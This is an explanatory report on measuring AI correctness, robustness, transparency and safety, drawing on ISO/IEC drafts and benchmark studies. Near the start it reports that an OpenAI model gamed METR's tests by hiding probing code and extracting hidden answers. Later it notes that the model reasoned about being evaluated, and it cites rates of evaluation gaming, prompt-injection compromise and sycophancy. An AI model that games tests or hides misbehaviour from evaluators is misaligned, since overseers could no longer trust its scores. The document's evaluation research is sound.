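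METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some runs Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated on the same agent software, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

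| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, so it had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

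The choice among the three rules depends on what the assessor wants to know. A buyer who needs working software should count cheating as failure, because code that passes a hidden test by reading the test may do nothing useful afterwards. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do has a harder problem, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding runs with cheating can also affect the result. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

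ISO/IEC's definition of functional correctness doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers results and their precision but not how the system got them. An assessor therefore has to specify in the requirements which methods the agent may use, and then check the agent's steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring an agent's entire trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of actions, and not only the final result. Even then, the score depends on how much cheating the assessor detects, because an undetected cheating run counts as a success.

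The problem didn't end with Sol, though Sol may be an extreme case. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, later measured how often models exploit gaps in an evaluation system instead of doing the task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ranking by task success could therefore change depending on whether successes gained by exploiting such gaps count. METR believes that the task's wording and the surrounding prompts also affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one set-up may not apply in another.

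### Robustness as a drop in correctness

An assessor can test a camera system under natural corruption such as rain or blur, changed conditions such as different road markings, and deliberate attack. She can report the drop in correctness as a difference or a ratio. Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio of accuracy under changed conditions to baseline accuracy, capped at 1. A detector that finds 90% of pedestrians in clear weather and 72% in rain would score 72/90, or 0.8.

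The difference and the ratio can rank detectors differently. Suppose one detector falls from 90% to 80% and another from 50% to 42%. The second is more robust by the difference, because it lost 8 points instead of 10, but the first is more robust by the ratio, with 0.89 against 0.84. Neither figure is much use for safety on its own. A detector that falls from 99% to 98% loses only one point and has a ratio of 0.99, yet it misses twice as many people. An assessor who cares about collisions should probably report the miss rate under each condition and use the summary score only for comparisons.

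For agents, the conditions that change are mostly instructions and tools. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change:

- They made tools fail at random, with a probability of 0.2, through faults such as timeouts and error messages.
- They altered the environment without changing its meaning, for instance by renaming the parameters of a tool or reformatting dates.
- They had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, so that "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan".

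Most models handled the faults and altered environments well, but their performance on paraphrases varied substantially. The researchers call this counterintuitive, because the models handled real technical failures better than changes in wording. They also caution that their perturbations cover only part of what an agent encounters in practice. Near-perfect scores may therefore mean only that the tests were easy.

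Their tests did not include attacks, but Gray Swan's used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. UA.News reports that the probability of compromise across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for the least vulnerable model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to 94.3% for the most vulnerable, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This probability differs from robustness as ISO/IEC defines it. A compromise also need not reduce functional correctness, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to copy a customer's address may still complete the customer's task correctly.

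### Testing compared with proof

An attacker who finds a pattern that hides a pedestrian from a detector has shown that the detector is vulnerable, but if the attacker finds no such pattern, a better attacker may still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the system's true robustness to that kind of attack.

In formal verification, the assessor defines a set of permitted changes to an input, such as making each pixel of an image brighter or darker by up to a stated amount, and tries to prove mathematically that none of them alters the model's output. If f(x) is the output for an image x and ε is the bound, the aim is to prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε.

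A simple example shows how a proof can cover infinitely many images. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever 2a − b is above zero, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. In the original image a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Since this is always above zero, no permitted change can stop the detector from reporting the pedestrian.

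A verifier that passes such ranges through the many layers of a real network usually gets wider ranges than the true ones. If the final range runs from −0.3 to 2.1, the proof fails, even if no image in the set fools the detector. The share of test images for which a proof succeeds is therefore a lower bound on true robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The gap between them is the assessor's remaining uncertainty about true robustness.

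In the first AI quality model, ISO/IEC refers assessors to the ISO/IEC 24029 series for methods of assessing robustness. The first part gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and the second covers formal methods. Formal proof is attractive for a car's braking system, but it covers only the input changes that someone has defined mathematically. For example, proving that the system recognises people despite limited changes in pixel brightness does not show that it will recognise a person in a carnival costume. Paraphrases are even harder to cover, because nobody has precisely defined all the sentences that mean the same as "cancel my subscription". Robustness results for language models will therefore probably come mainly from tests.

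### Scoring what companies disclose

The draft of 25023 has no measures for transparency or robustness, because it covers the general quality model, which contains neither. The best-known attempt to score transparency comes from university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It used 100 questions about disclosure, of which 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use.

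Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they gathered the information themselves. They then scored each indicator and gave the companies a chance to clarify. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which the researchers take as a sign that effort affects the score a good deal.

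The average transparency score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the scores are not fully comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025. But some of the decline in transparency is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

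The index measures only public disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which was still reporting on this third edition in October 2026, points out that a model can perform well while its developer discloses little, and vice versa. The indicators also count equally, so a company gains as much by disclosing how much water its training used as by disclosing its risk thresholds. A safety assessor should therefore look at the individual answers as well as the total.

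No company in the index adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results. This affects how far anyone can trust the correctness scores of general-purpose models. A model trained on a test may reproduce answers that it could not work out, and an outsider can't correct for this without knowing the overlap.

### Whether readers can use the information

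ISO/IEC's definition of transparency requires that appropriate information reaches the people who need it, which publishing a document does not guarantee. The index's original indicators came a little closer to measuring whether it does, because they covered whether laypeople could understand a developer's account of the risks. The corresponding indicator in the 2025 edition covers whether the developer discloses the risks it considered.

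An assessor would have to involve readers to test use directly. For the braking car, she could give drivers the manual and the dashboard, then ask whether the function works at night and what they should do when a warning light comes on. The share of correct answers would be one score. A better test would put the drivers in a simulator at dusk and record how many start to brake for themselves, since people can know a rule and still not act on it. Such a test takes longer and costs more than counting disclosures, and it has to be run separately for each group of readers.

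Rabanser and colleagues measured a narrower kind of useful information, which they call predictability. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. One measure, calibration, compares stated confidence with actual success. If an agent states 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 60 of them, it is off by 20 percentage points. Another measure, discrimination, is how often the agent was more confident about the success across all pairs of one successful and one failed task.

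An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its correct and incorrect results. If it completes 70% of its tasks and always claims 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its user can't tell which results to check. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and file handling, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Users therefore still couldn't rely on an agent's confidence to find its mistakes on open-ended work.

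### The draft measures for safety

The draft of 25023 has at least one measure for each of the five parts of safety. An annex recommends which measures to always use and which to use when appropriate.

| Part of safety | Measure | How the assessor computes it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | Domain hazard coverage | Hazards from the product's own operation under which it stayed within safe limits ÷ such hazards tested | Always |
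| Operational constraint | Successful behaviours for domain hazards | Operational hazards under which it stayed within safe limits ÷ operational hazards tested | When appropriate |
| Operational constraint | Operational domain coverage | Potential hazards that the analysis identified and the design mitigates ÷ potential hazards in the operational domain | Always |
| Operational constraint | Successful behaviours in the operational domain | 1 − (scenarios where the product failed to treat a hazard that the design had addressed ÷ scenarios for identified hazards) | When appropriate |
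| Risk identification | Risk identification coverage | Risk scenarios turned into test cases ÷ specified risk scenarios | Always |
| Risk identification | Successful handling of risks | 1 − (risk scenarios that the product failed to handle ÷ specified risk scenarios) | When appropriate |
| Risk identification | Level of safety risk | Impact and likelihood of each risk in a scenario, which the assessor can average | When appropriate |
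| Risk identification | Maximum level of safety risk | Probability × impact for each risk, with the highest level across all scenarios as the result | When appropriate |
| Fail safe | Malfunction recoverability | Scenarios where a malfunction occurs and the product enters a safe mode by itself ÷ specified risk scenarios | When appropriate |
| Hazard warning | Hazard warning responsiveness | Warnings given in time ÷ warnings due in that time | Always |
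| Safe integration | System safety integration | Safety functions that pass their tests in the integrated system ÷ all safety functions | When appropriate |

The best score on each of the nine ratios is 1. If testers expose the braking car to 50 hazards and it stays within safe limits in 48, it scores 48/50, or 0.96. An assessor can repeat the calculation after every software update to see whether the car has got worse. She can also identify the two hazards in which the car exceeded safe limits and ask the engineers to fix those failures. This is more information than most developers outside the safety-critical industries have, and it answers the complaint that the quality model lacks metrics.

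Some measures fit their definitions badly. Risk identification is defined as the product's own capability to recognise a dangerous course of events. But the measure that assessors should always use counts the scenarios that testers have turned into test cases, so it describes the test plan. A car that cannot foresee a collision could get full marks if its testers were thorough.

The fail-safe ratio has a different flaw, because its denominator includes scenarios in which nothing malfunctions. Suppose an assessor specifies 20 risk scenarios, five of them cause a malfunction, and the car enters a safe mode in all five. Read literally, the formula gives 5/20, or 0.25, even though the car behaved perfectly. Dividing by the five malfunction scenarios would be better, and the draft allows this if the assessor explains the change.

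The hazard-warning ratio is a form of recall and does not penalise false alarms. A car that sounds its alarm all day gives every warning that is due and scores 1, but its driver would soon stop listening. The assessor also needs a measure of false alarms, which the draft's hazard-warning table does not include.

### What a score of 0.96 leaves out

The car scores 0.96 whether the two hazards it failed were a loose kerbstone and a shopping trolley in an empty car park, or a child running out from behind a bus and a cyclist crossing at a junction. The ratio counts every hazard equally, regardless of severity.

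Two measures combine the impact of a safety risk with its likelihood. Suppose a car faces one risk in each of 50 scenarios, rated on the scale that the ISO/IEC draft suggests, from 1 for no safety risk to 7 for extreme, unavoidable harm. If 49 risks rate 1 and one rates 7, the mean is (49 + 7)/50, or 1.12, and the maximum is 7. A release rule based on the mean would probably allow the car's release, while one based on the maximum would prevent it. A note in the draft partly corrects the mean within a scenario by allowing the assessor to give the whole scenario the highest score if any risk falls in a zone she has marked as dangerous.

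Even these measures are coarse. Seven steps cover everything from no danger to mass death, and the steps are not necessarily equally spaced. The annex also recommends these measures only "when appropriate". The four measures for constant use are all simple counts, so an assessor who used only those would have no measure of severity.

Rabanser and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with agents. They use "safety" for limits on the damage that failures do in operation, which is wider than ISO/IEC's sense because it includes mistakes such as a wrong refund. Their score is 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations, with low, medium and high severity weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as an agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Few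 companies would consider the two equally safe if the first overcharged four customers by a few pence and the second exposed a customer's private data.

The researchers saw this coming, and they keep safety out of their overall average and report it separately. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare, but rare serious violations may account for most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An average from a modest number of tests may contain none of the few. (How many tests it takes to establish a low failure rate is a problem that safety-critical industries have studied for decades.)

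Hazards that nobody listed are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. If the car would also fail under ten unlisted hazards, its true score is 48/60, or 0.80, but the reported score will still be 0.96. Operational domain coverage has the same weakness, more severely. Its denominator is the number of potential hazards in the operational domain, but the assessor can only count those that somebody has found, so a team that searches less thoroughly can score higher.

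The assessor's choice of denominator also affects the score, even when she acts in good faith. If she splits "rain" into drizzle, showers and so on, adding 50 easy hazards that the car handles, the score rises to 98/100. ISO/IEC limits this somewhat, since the denominator should generally come from requirements or standards and anyone who modifies a measure has to give a reason. But a company often writes its own requirements, so an outside assessor should ask for the list of hazards before she looks at the ratio. ISO/IEC also warns that the values depend on the quality and extent of the testing.

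### Systems with no fixed operational domain

The safety measures fit a car's automated braking system fairly well, because analysts can list the hazards in its operational domain. A general-purpose language model has no such domain, so it has no definite number of potential hazards. An assessor could list 500 hazards for a chat assistant and report that it handled 480, but the resulting score of 0.96 would reflect her choice of hazards much more than the assistant's safety.

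An assessor can get further by testing a product built on the model than by testing the model alone. In the τ-bench tests that Rabanser and colleagues used, for example, the agent works in customer service with a known set of tools, so the researchers could set four rules in advance: the agent must make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify identity, and keep to the policy when customers argue against it. They then counted violations and found that wrong amounts were the most common. They used a language model as the judge, which introduced some errors. An airline could do much the same before deploying such an agent.

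Some of the draft measures suit this situation better than others. Safe integration fits well because a business building on someone else's model can test whether its safety functions still work once the model is in place, and again when the supplier changes the model. A fail-safe measure works if the business can define a safe state. For the airline, handing the conversation to a human employee would do. For a general chat assistant, ending the conversation is sometimes safe but may be harmful if, for instance, the user is in a medical emergency.

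The model's supplier has no single product to assess but can still define domains to measure, such as medical questions or access to a company's files, and report a ratio for each. Benchmarks of harmful behaviour do roughly this. The results hold only for those domains, and users will also apply the model in others.

All of these ratios are accurate only if a system behaves in use as it did under test. For a camera and a set of brakes, this depends mostly on whether the test conditions were realistic, but it is a less safe assumption for an advanced language model. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, but said it could become more worried about a successor that misbehaved much less, because the successor might have learned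 to avoid detection. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety ratio will be too high, and more tests of the same kind will not correct it.

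## Can a system be correct and robust and still be unsafe?

Yes, because correctness and robustness results mostly depend on how many errors a system makes, while its safety depends on how much those errors harm people. In an invented example, an assessor tests two pedestrian detectors, A and B, on the same 10,000 clear-weather scenes and 10,000 fog scenes. The only possible errors are false alarms and missed pedestrians, and she assigns a harm of 1 to each false alarm and 1,000 to each missed pedestrian.

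| Invented results | A, clear | B, clear | A, fog | B, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| False alarms | 199 | 80 | 999 | 160 |
| Missed pedestrians | 1 | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| Mean harm per scene | 0.12 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 4.02 |

B is more correct than A in both clear weather and fog. It is also more robust, because it keeps about 99% (98/99) of its clear-weather accuracy in fog, while A keeps about 92% (90/98). But B's mean harm in clear weather is (80 × 1 + 20 × 1,000)/10,000, or about 2, which is about 17 times A's. In fog, B's mean harm is about 20 times A's.

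The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If w is the harm of a miss, A does less harm in clear weather when 199 + w is smaller than 80 + 20w, or when w is above about 6.3. In fog the threshold is about 21.5. Anyone who thinks missing a pedestrian is more than 22 times as bad as braking for nothing should prefer A in both conditions.

The example also assumes that drivers leave A switched on. A gives a false alarm in one foggy scene out of ten, and many drivers would not put up with that. Suppose 1,000 of the foggy scenes contain a pedestrian. Because A misses every pedestrian when it is off, it does more harm than B if drivers switch it off for more than about 4% of their driving in fog. A's poor correctness could therefore make it unsafe by annoying drivers into switching it off, and a test on recorded footage would not reveal this.

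The example mostly shows that overall accuracy is a bad measure of correctness. With 1,000 pedestrians in each set of scenes, A's recall is 99.9% in both, while B's is 98% in clear weather and 96% in fog, so an assessor who reported recall separately would have seen the danger. But two detectors can have the same recall and precision and still differ in safety. One might miss 20 people standing on a distant pavement and detect them half a second later, while the other misses 20 who have just stepped off the kerb. The assessor could give the second kind of miss more weight, and keep refining the weights until her correctness score ranked detectors by safety. But she would have to get the weights from an analysis of hazards, so she would already be doing a safety assessment.

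### Safe but useless, and documented but dangerous

A system can also be safe without being correct or robust. Imagine a delivery robot that moves at walking pace and stops whenever its camera detects anything. Its correctness is poor because it mistakes bins and shadows for people, and it isn't robust because it hardly moves in fog. It is still safe in the ISO/IEC sense, since it endangers nobody.

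This works only because standing still is a safe state for a small robot on a pavement. If the same camera controlled a car's emergency brakes, a function that did nothing would let the car keep driving towards a pedestrian. Whether inaction is safe therefore depends on what happens without the system, and in medicine inaction can be very dangerous.

A system can also be transparent and still be unsafe. Suppose B's manufacturer publishes the whole table above, puts the fog results in the driver's manual and has evidence that drivers understand them. An assessor should rate B excellent for transparency, but B will still miss 40 pedestrians in 10,000 foggy scenes. The information can lead a buyer to choose A, a regulator to order a recall or a driver to slow down in fog, but it protects pedestrians only if somebody acts on it, which pedestrians cannot control.

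### Comparing scores across real models

These invented cases show that the results can diverge, but not how often they do. If safety scores nearly always rose with correctness, an assessor could rank models by correctness and skip the safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for dozens of models and safety benchmarks. It uses "safety" far more broadly than ISO/IEC does, to cover anything researchers had presented as a safety benchmark, including tests of bias, truthfulness and even how much people like a model's answers. The title refers to passing off general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

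They first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were widely spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that separates the models the most. If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and vⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the capability score of model i is

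Bᵢ₁v₁ + Bᵢ₂v₂ + … + Bᵢ₁₂v₁₂,

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 sets of scores. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. They measured the agreement between the capability ranking and each safety ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4 and 3 on safety. Two models' ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues call the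 result the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage.

For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They count correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
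| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Logical relations between sentences, with examples chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation, with a language model as judge | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other attacks | 65.5% |
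| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
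| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Correlations with the computing power used in training were similar for most of these, such as 79.8% for MT-Bench and 83.1% for TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability.

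Much of this result comes from which benchmarks were labelled as safety benchmarks. Most of those at the top of the table test whether a model gives good answers, which is close to functional correctness. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and the study includes it because its creators had suggested it for research on how people could supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The correlation of 77.7% is therefore unsurprising, but it is a useful warning to anyone who sees GPQA listed among safety results.

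Scores on two halves of the same benchmark can correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ tests for social bias. Some of its questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others supply the missing information, so they test reading comprehension. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, while scores on the unambiguous ones had a correlation of 76.8%. The BBQ paper presented the unambiguous questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues report that developers such as Google DeepMind still used them as a safety metric.

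### Robustness and calibration across models

In this study, whether robustness rose with correctness depended on the test. AdvGLUE adds attacks to tasks from an older benchmark, GLUE. Scores on the original tasks correlated with capability at 61.7%, and scores on the attacked versions at 65.5%, so the attacks made almost no difference to the ranking. This is probably partly because the AdvGLUE score is accuracy on the altered tasks, so a model that is better at the tasks will tend to score higher even if it loses as much accuracy under attack as a weaker one. Some early research on robustness used measures that corrected for this, but according to Ren and colleagues, later work moved away from them.

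Image classifiers show more clearly that greater correctness can accompany lower robustness. The researchers compared 63 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Accuracy on ordinary pictures correlated 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Its correlation with accuracy under a deliberate attack, which changes each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, was −41.8%. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary pictures therefore tended to be less robust against the attack, though this doesn't show what would happen if a developer hardened a particular classifier.

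The choice of formula can affect the result as much as the choice of test. Suppose one model gets 90% of its answers right and always states 90% confidence, and another gets 60% right and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the second. This makes the second model look much worse calibrated, although the scores differ only because it is less accurate.

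The Brier score is the sum of two terms, the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. A company that reports a better Brier score for its new model may therefore have improved the model's accuracy without changing its calibration.

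Ren and colleagues did not include transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index would not have worked as one, since it scores companies, not individual models. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether more correct or safer models also come with better information about them.

### How much a correlation proves

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, the benchmark ranks models in much the same order as capability does. A company can train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score go up and announce a safer product without having done any safety work. An assessor who already has correctness results will also learn little from such a benchmark about how models rank.

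A high correlation between capability and a safety property does not prove that the two are the same, or that the safety property is unimportant. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but measuring height is no substitute for a reading test. A medical assistant that repeats fewer myths is safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property will probably improve in more capable models if it correlates with capability. They object to developers claiming credit for the improvement, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. That is sensible advice for allocating research grants, but an assessor who has to approve one system needs to know how many myths it repeats, even if the answer was predictable.

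A buyer also can't use it to determine which of two models is safer. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 78.7% means that in about one pair of models in five, the more capable model has the lower score on the safety benchmark. The 26 chat models ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest open models of the time, but a buyer usually chooses among a few models of similar capability, and correlations tend to be weaker within a narrow range.

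A low correlation proves even less, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues warn that a low figure is little indication of a benchmark's quality. The sample is also small. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation beyond about 39% in either direction one time in twenty, and models from the same family are not really independent. The figures of −28.4% and −31.4% for jailbreaks are therefore compatible with no relationship, though they make it unlikely that resistance to jailbreaks rose strongly with capability in these models.

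Rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the models' scores are. Ren and colleagues saw few major differences between models on MACHIAVELLI, so its correlation of −49.9% may reflect a consistent ordering of nearly equal scores. They describe this correlation as low, although it is further from zero than their own 40% limit.

### Where more capable models did worse

The strongest negative correlations in the study, from −81.1% to −87.5%, are for WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and computer security whose answers could help an attacker. These figures follow almost directly from the scoring, because each correct answer lowers a model's safety score and more capable models know more. Ren and colleagues thought this so obvious that they omitted the arguments for and against that they gave for most other topics.

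The result is still relevant to assessing correctness and safety together, because here the correct answer is the source of danger. A model that answers every question correctly, however it is phrased, is perfectly correct and robust but has the worst possible WMDP score. WMDP measures only knowledge that could contribute to harm, so whether the model endangers anyone depends on who can use it and on the safeguards around it.

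Sycophancy is probably the better evidence that safety and correctness can diverge in real models. The benchmark doesn't force more capable models to agree with users more often, but they did, with a correlation of −66.8% for chat models and −65.6% for base models, which haven't been trained to be assistants. An assistant that goes along with a user's mistake about the dose of a medicine is dangerous, and better knowledge of pharmacology doesn't help if the assistant doesn't use it.

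Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not. ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, has a correlation of 82.2% with capability, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behaviour. Ren and colleagues caution against relying on this distinction without measuring, which is fair because it rests on three benchmarks.

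All of these figures come from models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for models from 2026. Developers can train a model specifically to disagree with users or to resist jailbreaks, which would change the correlations. Ren and colleagues believe that ANLI and ImageNet-A measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer did by 2024. They recommend calculating a correlation for every new safety benchmark and rechecking it regularly as training techniques change.

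### Severe errors in medical advice

Few of the benchmarks in that study measure safety in the ISO/IEC sense. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer. By mid-2026 its benchmark had 1,100 tasks, consisting of 100 real questions that doctors at an academic medical centre had sent to specialists and ten altered versions of each. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on how far the benefit outweighed the harm. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate action and an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate one. Each error counts as mild, moderate or severe.

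In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Both answers were fluent and specific, and a reader without medical training could hardly tell which was dangerous.

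Advice from 20 language models and four clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that did nothing in every case. It had a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Unlike the delivery robot, which can safely stand still, a medical adviser that does nothing can harm a patient by leaving an infection untreated. A test that counted only harmful recommendations would give this adviser a perfect safety score, because it never recommends a wrong drug or a needless operation.

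A cautious system can fail in the same way. In an earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues compared safety with what they called restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Across 177 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Models that recommended almost anything did harm. The most restrained models also did harm because they made few recommendations and left out necessary care, which gave them high precision but low recall.

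The rates depend on which cases were chosen and on the raters' opinions, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real clinics. The cases were outpatient questions hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and doctors would normally review the advice before acting on it.

### Does medical knowledge predict safe advice?

Wu and colleagues point out that language models had already reached the top of the traditional tests of medical knowledge, yet some gave potentially dangerous advice in up to a quarter of cases. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe, although the models with more knowledge could still be the safer ones.

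In the earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues also compared the models' results with their scores on public benchmarks. They concluded that a model's age, size, use of a reasoning mode and performance on general benchmarks did not reliably predict its results. That wording leaves room for a moderate correlation. In the mid-2026 version, they are more careful and call it unclear whether gains in knowledge can stand in for safe and complete medical care. Caution is also warranted because once every model scores near the maximum on a knowledge test, the test can hardly separate them and will correlate weakly with any other measure.

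Robustness and safety seemed to go together in this benchmark. Every model did worse on altered versions of the cases, which changed details but not the right advice. The clinical tools had made the fewest severe errors, and their performance also dropped less than that of the general models. The comparison included only four clinical tools, so this pattern is only suggestive.

The benchmark's main summary score is a kind of correctness score weighted by severity. It combines precision and recall, counting a moderate error 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe error 24 times as much, roughly as the assessor did with her false alarms and missed pedestrians. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable near those values, not because anyone had judged a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital that considers a preventable death thousands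 of times worse than a mild side effect should look at the rate of severe errors instead of the summary score.

### Doctors who used the AI and doctors who did not

In a clinic, the system that affects the patient is usually a model and a doctor together. Wu and colleagues tested this combination in a randomised study of 101 licensed physicians in the United States, mostly in internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two with only conventional resources such as internet searches, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI tools. Their plans were scored in the same way as the models' answers.

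The physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but many did not use it even when they could. The difference was larger between cases in which they used it and cases in which they didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence, because physicians chose when to use the AI, and those who did may have differed in skill or faced easier cases.

Physicians with AI assistance still scored below the leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with the assistant and often left out useful recommendations it had given them. According to Wu and colleagues, if the physicians had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the assistant.

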